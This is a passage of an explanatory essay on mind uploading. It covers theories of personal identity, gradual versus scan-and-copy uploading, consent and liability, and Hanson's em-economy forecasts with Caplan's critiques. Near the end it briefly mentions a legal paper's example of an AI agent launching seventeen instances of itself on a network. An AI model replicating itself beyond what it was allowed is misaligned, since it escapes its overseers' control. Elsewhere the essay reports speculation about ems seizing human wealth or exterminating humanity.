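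- Independence: whether Marta survives as the em in the red room doesn't depend on what happens in the green room.
- Two people: the ems see different things and can argue with each other, so they are different people.
- Ordinary identity: if Marta is the em in the red room and also the em in the green room, those ems are the same person.

The claims can't all be true. If copying preserves Marta and the rooms are independent, she is the em in the red room and, by the same reasoning, the em in the green room. Both ems would then have to be the same person, but there are two of them. The main theories avoid the contradiction in different ways.

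| Theory | What happens to Marta | What the theory gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily or brain continuity | She died in the scan, and two new people have her memories | Survival by copying |
| Closest continuer | She would have survived as a single em, but neither em is closer to her than the other, so she is neither | Independence |
| Branching identity | She continues as both ems | Ordinary identity |
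| Parfit's view | She is neither em, but she has with each of them what matters in survival | The assumption that what matters in survival requires identity |
| No fact of the matter | "Is she the em in the red room?" has no true answer | The assumption that the question must have a yes or no answer |

People who accept survival by copying usually think that identity consists in psychological continuity. As the philosopher Eric Olson explains, the em's mental properties would resemble Marta's and result from them, just as hers today resemble and result from yesterday's. Theories based on bodily continuity instead require the same organism or brain, so under them the em is clearly not Marta. Their supporters still have to decide when gradual replacement destroys a brain.

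On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If Marta's brain survived the scan, she would be the woman who walked out of the clinic. If her brain was destroyed and two equally good ems were run, neither would be the closest, so she would not survive. A technician could then have saved her life by leaving one of the ems switched off. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on outside facts, such as whether a second em is running.

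Michael Cerullo, quoted by Inverse, concludes that identity can branch into several copies, each with a consciousness continuous with the original's. Carboncopies argues that branching applies even when a person stays awake during nondestructive uploading, and disputes the common belief that the stream of consciousness stays behind in the old brain.

In another version, a person is something like a novel, which exists in many copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that there could then be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. This keeps ordinary identity but gives up the claim that the ems are two people. That seems a lot to give up, because burning the em in the red room would hurt whoever is in there, even though burning one copy of a novel doesn't hurt the novel.

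The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care less about identity. In one of his cases, surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies and both halves go on working. The original person can't be identical to two different people, but is psychologically continuous with both to the same degree. Parfit called this continuity "relation R" and thought it was what matters in survival.

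The reasoning is persuasive in Marta's case. If waking up as the only em would give her everything she wants from survival, starting a second em next door takes nothing away from the first, so it would be odd to call the result death. Parfit also thought that in some cases "Is it really her?" is an empty question. Once we know everything about the brains, the memories and how one brain led to the other, there may be nothing more to find out.

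The blog Cold Takes goes further. Its author regards his past and future selves as other people whom he happens to care about, so he wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and created a copy elsewhere. Most people probably couldn't be this relaxed. Parfit's view handles branching well, but Chalmers notes that it leaves the awkward question of whether BioDave and DigiDave have the same rights. Anyone who holds the view must also decide whether relation R counts when a scanner, rather than a living brain, carries it from one day to the next.

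### Whether gradual uploading is safer

Many people would accept gradual uploading but refuse a destructive scan. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this combination is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then compare both with instant replacement, in which artificial neurons sit beside the real ones and all take over at once when someone flips a switch.

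Both scan-and-copy and instant replacement move each neuron's function to a new place. Scan-and-copy may move it across the room, while instant replacement moves it about 10 to 100 microns within the skull, because an artificial neuron can't occupy exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces. Over a whole brain, these small moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why survival should end at any particular distance. If it faded with distance instead, two identical brains would contain different proportions of the original person depending on their locations.

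Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. Replacing a brain's neurons over 100 days means replacing about 10,000 every second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million. There seems to be no speed at which a patient would suddenly stop surviving. They conclude that people survive either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither. They think people survive both, but someone who thinks both are fatal could accept the argument too.

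Heaps of sand raise a similar puzzle, since no single grain turns a heap into something else. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a large mound differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute about uploading is over whether there is any difference at all.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives a reason to distinguish gradual from instant replacement. A tree that grows new leaves every spring is still the same tree, but if someone replaced all its cells in an instant, it would be a new one. Weber thinks speed is only a sign of what matters, which is that an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within (philosophers call this immanent causation). A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it counts as established and can help keep the object going while other parts change.

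Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If *N* is the number of parts, *r* the number replaced per unit of time, and *k* the time a new part needs, the share of established parts soon settles at

*L* = 1 − *r* × *k* / *N*

Replacing one part per unit of time gives 97 per cent, five parts 85 per cent and ten parts 70 per cent. Replacing everything at once leaves no established parts to carry the object forward. On this account, gradual uploading slowly turns one brain into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy one brain and supply another.

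Weber would still have to explain how quickly an artificial neuron becomes established, because the formula's result depends on it. In a brain of 86 billion neurons, replacing a million per second keeps *L* above 99 per cent if each artificial neuron becomes established within about 14 minutes. If that takes a whole day, no new neuron is established by the time the surgeons remove the last old one. Nobody knows how to measure *k* for a neuron, or whether there is anything to measure.

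Weber also has to assume that a person survives only as long as a continuing brain supports their mental life. On a psychological theory that accepts any causal link between earlier and later mental states, a scan would be no worse than a gradual upload. Weber calls the stricter view arguably the standard one but doesn't claim to have proved it. The argument does show that preferring gradual uploading isn't a simple mistake. A gradual upload is at least as good as a scan on all these theories, so Marta should choose it if she ever has the option and both work equally well.

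Hanson says in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* that an em can travel at the speed of light by moving its brain from one computer to another. This is effectively a second scan and copy. If Weber is right, the journey probably kills the em and creates a new person with its memories.

### Objections to uploading of any kind

Other critics think no kind of uploading would work. *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (Pigliucci, 2014) replies to Chalmers in the same book. One of its objections, quoted in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor helped to found the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation, but he later argued that this was true only of specialised, "modular" processes. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the "global" processes,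 which on this view are not computational in any strong sense. The computational theory would then be incomplete, and a mind would not be just a program that someone could move to another machine.

This objection is weaker against ems than against some other ideas about machine minds. An em's computer calculates what neurons do, and it can do this even if thinking is not a computation, just as a computer can model a river that computes nothing. Fodor's distinction therefore doesn't show that an em would behave differently from the original. Pigliucci may still be right that the em would lack consciousness. If so, the em would have no experiences, and we wouldn't need a theory of identity to conclude that Marta had not survived as the em.

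Wang argues that continuing as an upload is pointless if the upload isn't conscious, and that if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to it and not to the person scanned. The second claim depends on experience being tied to particular hardware, so it will mainly convince people who already think identity depends on the body.

According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, thinks that hopes of uploading rely on a hidden dualism, because people who claim to be materialists talk as if the mind could leave the brain and enter a computer. This is a fair criticism of some enthusiasts, but it doesn't affect Parfit's view, which doesn't require anything to move from the brain to the computer.

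### How ems might see the ending of a copy

Hanson expects most ems to be spurs, copies made for one short task and then ended or retired, so they would face these questions at work. In his talk, he compares a spur to a guest who takes a drug at the start of a party and will remember nothing of the party the next day. Towards the end, the guest could think, "I am about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember me," or "I will go on tomorrow, but I won't remember this."

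Hanson predicts that ems will take the second attitude because it helps them get along, "not because it's philosophically correct". In *The Age of Em*, he says that ems will see such a copy, when it ends, as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. His talk gives the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies of him worked each day. Each did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next day.

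Hanson's prediction about attitudes is plausible. His 1994 article argued that cheap copying would let evolution shape values again, so that most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. An em who panicked at the end of every task would get less work and so leave fewer copies. Calm would therefore spread whether or not the belief behind it was true, so its popularity among ems would be no evidence that a spur survives the end of its task.

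The comparison with the party works well if psychology is what matters. The guest and the spur each lose a few hours of memories, and in each case someone has the other memories the next morning. But the remaining em never had memories of the spur's afternoon to forget, because it spent that afternoon doing something else. The guest's brain is also still there in the morning, while the spur's brain model has stopped, so someone who thinks that survival requires a continuing brain should say that the guest survives and the spur doesn't.

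Exolymph (2016) makes a similar objection to Hanson's 1994 remark that upload soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, arguing that going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. The backup saves the army a trained soldier and spares the soldier's family a good deal of grief, but the soldier who is about to be shot might reasonably want to go on living.

The word "choose" is also problematic. An em decides in the morning to make a spur, and the spur remembers making that decision. By evening the spur may have changed its mind, but it is the one facing an ending, not the em that made the decision.

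### After a minute, a day and a year

Another approach is to ask what a copy would lose by ending after different periods of separate life. Suppose an em of Marta splits in two, and one copy goes to another room to translate a contract. These periods should be measured in subjective time, since a kilo-em lives through a year in less than nine hours.

Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, notes that copies share everything until they branch and have different experiences afterward. After a minute, a copy differs from the other em only in having seen a different desk and translated half a sentence. If the copy ends then, nearly everything she cares about continues through the other em, who has the same friends, plans and skills. But the other em can't satisfy her interest in avoiding pain. If her virtual desk catches fire and burns her, she suffers even if the other em is comfortable.

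After a day, the copy has finished the contract. She may also have quarrelled with the client, made up with him, and promised to ring him in the morning. The client now has an interest in what happens to her. A written note would let the other em make the call but would not give her the memory of the day, so if the operators want to know whether the copy minds ending, they have to ask the copy.

After a year, a note would not be enough. She may have learned Hungarian, fallen in love and made friends who have never met the other em. Telling her that another Marta will live on would be little comfort, just as Chalmers would take little comfort in being told that his twin will survive. Her partner would not accept the other em as a replacement, and the other em might not want the relationship.

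One year is about a fortieth of Marta's life so far, so a test based on shared memories would treat the two as almost the same person. But their interests, which concern the future and the people they love now, can change much faster than their store of memories. Hanson says it isn't clear whether an em's identity degrades continuously or in steps as copies grow apart. It may do both, since skills build up slowly but a single conversation can commit someone to a new life.

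### Consent before a scan

Before any em exists, Marta has to decide whether to be scanned. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which reports Sandberg's views, compares a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Nobody will be able to tell her family afterwards whether it succeeded, because a faithful em, if it can feel anything, will wake up feeling sure that it is Marta.

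Someone deciding whether to be scanned can roughly estimate her chance of surviving as an em. Suppose she gives the model a 90 per cent chance of being faithful, a faithful em a 60 per cent chance of being conscious, and a conscious, faithful em a 50 per cent chance of being her. Her chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 per cent. This might appeal to someone with a month to live, but a healthy forty-year-old should probably decline. People who have their brains preserved after death face a similar choice, and Chalmers suggests that their views about uploading should affect the instructions they leave. Someone who trusts only gradual uploading could ask to stay preserved until doctors can revive the brain itself.

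Marta can consent to the destruction of her own brain, but her consent shouldn't decide what happens to the em. If the em is somebody else, it hasn't agreed to anything. If it is Marta, she may have changed her mind, as patients in medical trials are free to do. Either way, the operators should ask the em for its own consent as soon as it can answer.

The agreement should also say how many copies the clinic may run and who controls the scan. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg worries that people might copy digital minds illegally and dispute who owns brain scans. Early scans may be flawed, and Sandberg thinks we would have a duty to care for any brain-damaged emulations that resulted. A clinic shouldn't start making emulations unless it can afford to provide that care for decades.

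### Property, promises and shared guilt

Courts could decide who owns Marta's flat without first settling whether the em is Marta. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat the continuation of identity as partly a social construction, which seems right for property. Marta could leave the flat to the em in her will even if it is a different person. If a nondestructive scan leaves her alive, she should keep the flat, because otherwise anyone who stole her scan could claim a share.

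Property is harder to assign when there are two ems. Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and what to do about inactive backups. An equal split between running ems seems fair if nobody has agreed on anything else, but giving backups a share would reward people for storing extra copies of themselves. Marta could prevent many disputes by writing down how to divide her property before the scan, since both ems would remember thinking the division was reasonable.

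Different promises need different rules because people make them for different reasons. If Marta owed a friend money, the friend should still get it back, but only once, after she becomes two people. If she promised to keep a secret, both ems should keep it, since both know it. If she promised to marry someone, the ems and the fiancé will have to discuss what to do about the promise.

If Marta did something wrong before she was scanned, one em can't be guilty of it without the other. Suppose she embezzled money from an employer, and both ems remember doing it. The employer should get the money back only once, but a ban on handling other people's accounts makes sense for both ems. Prison is harder to assign, because giving each em the full sentence doubles the punishment for one theft, while dividing the sentence gives criminals a reason to copy themselves. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a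 Feature* proposes treating a person in such cases as a type that can have several instances. This could explain why both ems are guilty, but deciding how much punishment each deserves would require further principles.

If one em embezzles after the split, the other is innocent unless they planned it together beforehand. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what an em knew and intended. Investigators could run a copy archived just before the split and question it, but they would then be responsible for looking after that copy.

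An em could try to escape liability for a fraud by planning it, making a spur to carry it out, and letting the spur end that evening. Hanson expects clans, the groups of copies descended from one human, to share legal liability, which would give an em's relatives a reason to watch for this. His party comparison also supports holding the em liable. A guest who breaks a window and forgets about it still owes the host for the damage, so an em who regards a spur as a part of itself that it chose not to remember should expect to be liable for what the spur did.

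## Estimating how many ems there would be and how they would live

A clinic that held Marta's scan could run one em of her or a million. Hanson expects the number to depend mainly on whether a copy can earn more than its computer, electricity and cooling cost. If it can, somebody will usually be willing to pay for it. Most of his forecasts about ems, from their wages to their working hours, start from this reasoning.

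### The contract lawyer

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing but her mind. The argument then goes like this:

1. The copy arrives trained. It needs no childhood or law school and can start drafting contracts at once.
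2. The original agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy will have her values, so she only has to ask how little she would be willing to live on herself.
3. The copy doesn't need any savings. A lender can buy its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages.
4. Lenders and lawyers go on making copies for as long as the expected wage is above this minimum. Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls.
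5. The wage stops falling near the lowest figure that any capable lawyer who accepts copying will work for.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 human lawyers earn $150,000 a year each, and that clients spend a fixed $1.5 billion a year on contracts. An em lawyer costs $20,000 a year to run. She also repays $4,000 a year on her loan and wants $6,000 for everything else, so she will accept $30,000. The first copy earns five times that, so lenders fund more copies until there are 50,000 lawyers earning $30,000 each. By then, most of the original 10,000 have lost their jobs.

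If another em would accept $25,000, copies of her would take over the work, and there would be 60,000 of them. If the cost of running an em then fell by half, the wage would drop to $15,000 and the number of ems would rise to 100,000. Cheaper computers would therefore mostly increase the number of ems rather than make each one richer.

Human wages have risen for a few centuries because wealth has grown faster than people could raise children. Factories could make ems as quickly as they make other machines, so Hanson expects wages to fall back to the low levels of earlier history.

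### Why a few willing people are enough

Most people would probably refuse to have thousands of copies of themselves living in poverty, but their refusal would make little difference to wages. If 999 out of 1,000 lawyers refuse, copies of the remaining one can still do all the work. If only one lawyer were willing, though, that lawyer's clan (the group of copies) could limit its numbers to keep fees high, so Hanson assumes there are too many willing lawyers for them to conspire to do this.

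Lenders would speed up copying by looking for capable people who value life even when it is hard, since those people are the most likely to repay. But Hanson doesn't expect ems to end up as poor as possible. Ems who copied themselves just because they liked company would run out of money, and those who were too reluctant to copy themselves would be outnumbered. After many rounds of copying, most of the population would be ems whose copies paid for themselves.

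A limit on copying would have to work almost everywhere. In the invented market, a regulator who wanted lawyers to earn $100,000 would have to hold their number at 15,000, and anyone who secretly ran one more could gain $70,000 a year. Contracts are easy to send over a network, so the extra lawyer could be in another country. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploads. In his book, he accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

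He may be a little too pessimistic about this, because a limit can be useful even if some people evade it. With 3,000 illegal lawyers on top of the permitted 15,000, the wage would still be about $83,000. Hiding millions of ems would be harder, because they would need a lot of hardware and electricity.

Hanson would rather have governments tax copies than forbid them, and give the money to the people who lose out. A tax of $10,000 a year on each em lawyer would raise the wage to $40,000 and reduce the number to 37,500. The tax would bring in $375 million, or $37,500 for each of the 10,000 human lawyers. In a footnote, he admits that if each copy counts as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

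### The figures and their assumptions

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts numbers on this world. They are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

| Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Almost all wages fall once 1,000 humans have been scanned | The resulting ems compete for jobs, and engineers have also found about 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds |
| Wages settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities | Markets are competitive, regulation is light and nobody effectively limits copying |
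| Most wages go to 1,000 clans | Employers can copy the best worker for a job and don't have to hire the next best |
| Working ems typically run at about 1,000 times human speed | The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, and slower ems would find their jobs changing before their careers ended |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | Factories can reproduce their own mass that fast, and can make workers as fast as machines |
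| The whole era lasts a year or two | The pattern of the forager, farming and industrial eras continues |

The growth forecast is the hardest to believe. For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. He estimates that machine shops and factories today take one to three months to produce machines equivalent to the ones they contain. He also argues from history that if the next era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy will double every week to month.

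In his Econlib review, Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim." He pointed to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

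Caplan has the stronger argument here. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little to extrapolate from, and a factory that can copy its own machines in a month still needs mines, power stations and permission to build. But wages would fall even without monthly doubling, as long as factories produced ems faster than the demand for labour grew.

Economic growth matters far more for the number of ems. If their population grew in step with the economy, a thousand ems would become a trillion after about 30 doublings, which would take two and a half years at one doubling a month. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so if ems only doubled the growth rate, the same increase would take more than two centuries. This calculation is rough because ems could multiply faster than the economy at first, while they were taking over human jobs. Still, a forecast of trillions within a few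 years depends on both cheap copying and an economy that doubles every month or so.

### A day of 86 seconds

A kilo-em's day lasts about 86 seconds by a human clock. Hanson expects it to spend perhaps half of that, or 12 subjective hours, at work. Its fifty-year career would take 18 days of human time, less than the economy would take to double. An em running at human speed would have to learn new work constantly because the economy would double many times during its career.

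Speed also determines where ems live. Kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second. Longer trips would be very unpleasant, since an hour on a hypersonic airliner would feel like forty days, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calculates in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few dense, hot cities.

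Spurs would do most of the work, in tasks that often take about an hour of subjective time. An employer saves a factor of two or three by using a spur, but loses whatever the spur would have learned from the job. In Alexander's example, a surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and the hospital saves a copy of her the next morning. The hospital runs the copy until it gets tired, ends it, and starts another, so it never has to pay for her to sleep again. A company could also keep one em on permanent holiday and make a thousand copies of him every morning to do the work, each remembering only holidays.

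Clans would do for ems much of what families and companies do for us. Hanson expects clans to borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units, and expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our relatives. The biggest clans would each have one name, like "John". Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from only a few hundred humans. These people would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state, and would tend to be married, religious, conscientious and good at getting up early.

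Perhaps 20 per cent of ems would do physical tasks, according to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. The rest would mostly work in plain virtual offices and spend their free time in beautiful virtual places, where they would be safe from physical violence. They would worry instead about having their minds stolen. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole just one copy of an upload could make millions of duplicates and torture them into working.

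Minds become less flexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. It could retire cheaply by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, running an em at human speed costs $100 a year, and the em has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed it needs only 10 cents a year, which its savings would earn indefinitely in a bond paying 1 per cent. The em would then experience about a week every twenty years. If Hanson's era lasts two years, the em will experience less than 18 hours of it, and any life after that depends on whether its hardware keeps running in the next era.

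### Caplan's objection about slavery

Caplan thinks most ems would in effect be slaves. He argues that most people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human, so the law would not protect ems. Humans would decide which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. He thinks the only selfish reason for not treating workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker is capable of. With ems, employers could find out by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to do their best. They could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it did worse. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan expected people to treat ems much as they treat videogame characters.

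Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that nobody gets creative or careful work out of the world's most productive people by torturing them. Caplan offered the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb.

Hanson then read up on the history of slavery and wrote *The Future of Slavery* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes full control, in which an owner directs a slave's work by threatening pain, from looser arrangements in which slaves doing complex jobs kept some freedom and some of their income. In the loosest arrangement, people owe a debt but choose their own work. He expects most em jobs to be complex, so debt should usually be enough for whoever paid for the copy. The first ems would also be successful volunteers from a world that forbids slavery. But he gives no firm assurance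 that ems would not be enslaved, and notes that if slavery became legal, copies of one productive slave could fill every slave job.

Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016) quotes this passage in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* and objects that some of Hanson's statements are simply wrong. In the 1860 census, slaves were about a third of the population of the slave states.

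A better argument in Hanson's book is that low wages leave little for a slave owner to take. The em lawyer on $30,000 spends $20,000 on running costs and $4,000 on her loan. Someone who enslaved her could seize at most the remaining $6,000, and would lose money if fear and the cost of guarding her reduced her output by more than a fifth. But Hanson allows wages of up to four times the cost of hardware and utilities. A lawyer on $80,000 would have $60,000 worth taking, less any debts, so slavery could be very profitable.

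Supervision would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on ordinary em workers once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their lives. Owners would have to rely on em overseers, who might sympathise with the workers or might be cruel, as human overseers often were. So slavery doesn't follow from cheap copying alone, but the laws in force when the first ems arrive would matter a great deal.

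### Docile minds and rich humans

Caplan also predicts that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, because such ems would obey without threats, which is cheaper. He thinks this would make most of Hanson's details about em society wrong. When Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan judged the book 80 per cent wrong. Hanson recounted the same verdicts and got 63 per cent, or 31 per cent without the objections that depended on robot-like ems, so much of their disagreement is about whether ems would be like that.

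Hanson replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He also found that psychologists group docility with traits that accompany neuroticism, which makes people less productive. This is reasonable evidence about today's workers, but they can resign, and no employer can test a thousand copies of one person before choosing which to keep. Hanson himself predicted in 1994 that investors would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". That is fairly close to Caplan's view, though a pliable person can still have a personality.

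Hanson and Caplan also disagree about the biological humans. Hanson calls them marginalised because they would be outnumbered and would live far from the em cities. Caplan objects that humans would start out owning nearly everything, and that having employees does not marginalise shareholders. If the economy doubled every month, even modest savings could become a fortune. Hanson accepts that humans could own most of the em world for a while, and says he chose the word "marginalised" because so many people complained about no longer being at the centre of things.

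Humans' wealth might not be safe from ems. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, and calculates a risk of about 40 per cent per human year. That requires about a hundred generations in a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be forty generations in a year, and the risk would be about 18 per cent. Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans alone because both would rely on the same laws and banks, much as today's workers don't rob the retired. But after a debate with Caplan, he put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30 per cent "at most" in the comments at Econlib (2016).

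### Whether anything human would remain

Alexander accepts most of what Hanson says about how ems would live, but fears what competition would do to them next. Hanson suggests that some ems might have their minds adjusted to suppress sexual desire and save time. Alexander expects employers to go much further. They could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant that never wears off and has no effect on the body, so that their minds could not wander. Worse, they could control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward, making ems want whatever their employers wanted.

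Alexander sees this as a step towards the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. In this economy, companies run by algorithms make batteries for trucks that carry materials to other companies run by algorithms, and nobody at the end of the chain enjoys anything. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that and a world of fully adjusted ems.

In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that people get more done when they take breaks, that they notice problems while their minds wander that they would miss while concentrating, and that love and friendship help them work together. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and also writes long essays, is exactly the kind of person an em economy would copy, mostly unchanged.

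This is a good reply about early ems, because nobody would understand their brains well enough to remove much without breaking something. It is much less comforting about later ones. By its logic, friendship survives only as long as it is profitable, and a company that found a way to do without it could make a million copies of the result. Hanson concedes that he can't offer any long-term assurance.

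### Hanson's case that the lives are worth living

Hanson writes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". His main reason comes from the earlier example of the lawyer, who agrees to a copy only if she expects the copy to be glad to exist. If she chooses many poor copies over a single rich one, he infers that she prefers it, as parents may prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. Selection then favours people who feel the same way. He also asks readers to consider the em world from the point of view of the people in it before rejecting it.

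This argument has some merit, since outsiders are often wrong about which lives are worth living. But the lawyer agrees before the copy exists, and she may misjudge what it is like to draft contracts for a century. The argument also fails for any em whose owner copied it without asking, or adjusted it until it approved of its own life. It is strongest for ems who made the choice themselves and carry on even though they can still change their minds.

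Hanson also gave Caplan scores, published at Econlib (2016), for three futures on a scale from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop any AI and eventually die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em era, and a 4.9 to reaching it but losing all biological humans a year later. Caplan was appalled that human extinction lowered the score by only a tenth of a point. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge loss if the whole future is worth a huge amount. His 5 also includes the chance that civilisation would continue beyond the em era, so it isn't simply a rating of how good ems' lives would be.

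### The scenario after 2026

Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He based this on informal talks with experienced AI researchers, who typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in twenty years. At that rate, they would advance another 25 to 50 per cent in a century, roughly the time he expected emulation to take. Alexander objected that AI researchers in published surveys expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists about emulation. He added that engineers usually get something working before they understand the biology, as when they built cars without copying muscles.

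Alexander was right about the order. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing for each. There is no agreed scale for measuring "halfway to human ability", and mathematics is only one kind of work, but a field less than halfway there seems unlikely to be able to do this. Meanwhile, the most advanced working model of a complete brain is still a simplified model of a fruit fly's.

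The mechanism Hanson described for ems now seems to apply to AI first. In *AI is Acceleration* (Overcoming Bias, February 2026), he wrote that the population of AIs "(and ems)" can grow very fast, so once AIs can replace almost all human labour, wages should fall to what it costs to run an AI. He advised people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. The argument for explosive growth is now made about AI too. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports the economist Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

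Hanson argued in 1994 that treating uploads as property would be especially unwise, because segregated groups are the ones that tend to rebel. In September, he extended this warning to AIs in *Beware Othering AIs* on Overcoming Bias, where he criticises people who regard AIs as barbarians that humans must enslave to be safe. He recalls that Americans once defended slavery by claiming that freed slaves would kill them all.

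Hanson has not dropped the idea of ems, and in 2026 he gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one per cent chance of happening. The em economy may still meet that threshold, for instance if AI research stalls or governments stop it. But he also wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran on competitively priced hardware, which could now happen before the era begins.

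If an AI can draft contracts for $5,000 a year, an em lawyer who costs $20,000 a year to run can't earn enough to pay for her computer. Lenders would have no reason to copy her, and the forecast of trillions of working ems would fail. Ems might still find work where clients insisted on a human mind. Others might exist because they wanted to go on living, their families missed them, or researchers were studying them. There could be very few of them or, if AI made hardware cheap enough, a great many. Nobody would have selected them for hard work, and they might have plenty of leisure, but they would depend on their savings or on someone else to pay for their electricity.

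## Counting copies and fast minds

Each living human body has one brain, all human brains run at about the same speed, and nobody can copy an adult overnight. A census that counts bodies therefore also counts minds, and it gives a fair idea of how much life those minds are living.

Counting bodies does not work for ems. An em may have no body outside a virtual city, or it may use three robots in a day, and one robot may carry a different em on each shift. Counting computers does not work either, because one machine might run a thousand slow ems, while a single fast em might need a whole rack of them.

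Counting simulated worlds would be even worse, because one virtual city may hold no minds and another may hold millions. A law that protected every simulated world equally would give both cities the same weight. An em who works in one virtual city, eats in another and sleeps in a third is still one mind. If an operator duplicates a city but keeps running only one set of brain models, the number of people stays the same.

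### Four ways to count

The most obvious unit for counting ems is the running process, a brain model that a computer is executing now. Another is the stream of experience, one continuous series of experiences. If ems are conscious, the two counts usually match, but they may differ when processes are exact duplicates. Subjective years measure the total time ems live by their own reckoning. Counting by clan treats all the copies of one human as a single unit.

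Suppose a firm runs 1,000 kilo-ems for a calendar year, all copies of Marta, the translator. It also runs 1,000 spurs, 20 copies of each of 50 people, for one subjective hour each.

| Unit | The kilo-ems | The spurs |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Streams of experience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subjective time | 1,000,000 years | 1,000 hours, or about 42 days |
| Clans | 1 | 50 |

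Suppose a fault gives everyone in both groups a headache for as long as they run, and the firm can fix it for only one group. If the firm counts clans, it should help the spurs, by 50 to 1. If it counts subjective time, it should help the kilo-ems, by nearly nine million to one. If it counts streams, the groups tie, and one extra spur would break the tie.

Subjective time seems like the right unit for headaches, because the firm wants to prevent as much pain as it can. The number of individuals would matter more if the firm were deciding which group to end without asking them, since each individual may have a view on being ended. A historian who wanted to preserve a variety of people might reasonably count clans.

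Counting clans instead of individuals can reverse a policy's effect. Hanson writes that in an em economy, redistribution between families, the kind governments have mostly practised, would take from poor individuals and give to rich ones. If one clan has a million lawyers earning $30,000 each and another has 100 celebrities earning $300,000 each, the lawyers' clan has a thousand times the total income. A tax that evened out clan incomes would therefore take money from the lawyers and give it to the celebrities.

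Courts may need a different unit for counting copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and discusses whether there is now one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that rule, a thousand spurs of Marta who have just started the same job might be a single agent. That count could be sensible when a client sues over a bad translation, but it would be a poor guide to how many of the spurs a fire would hurt.

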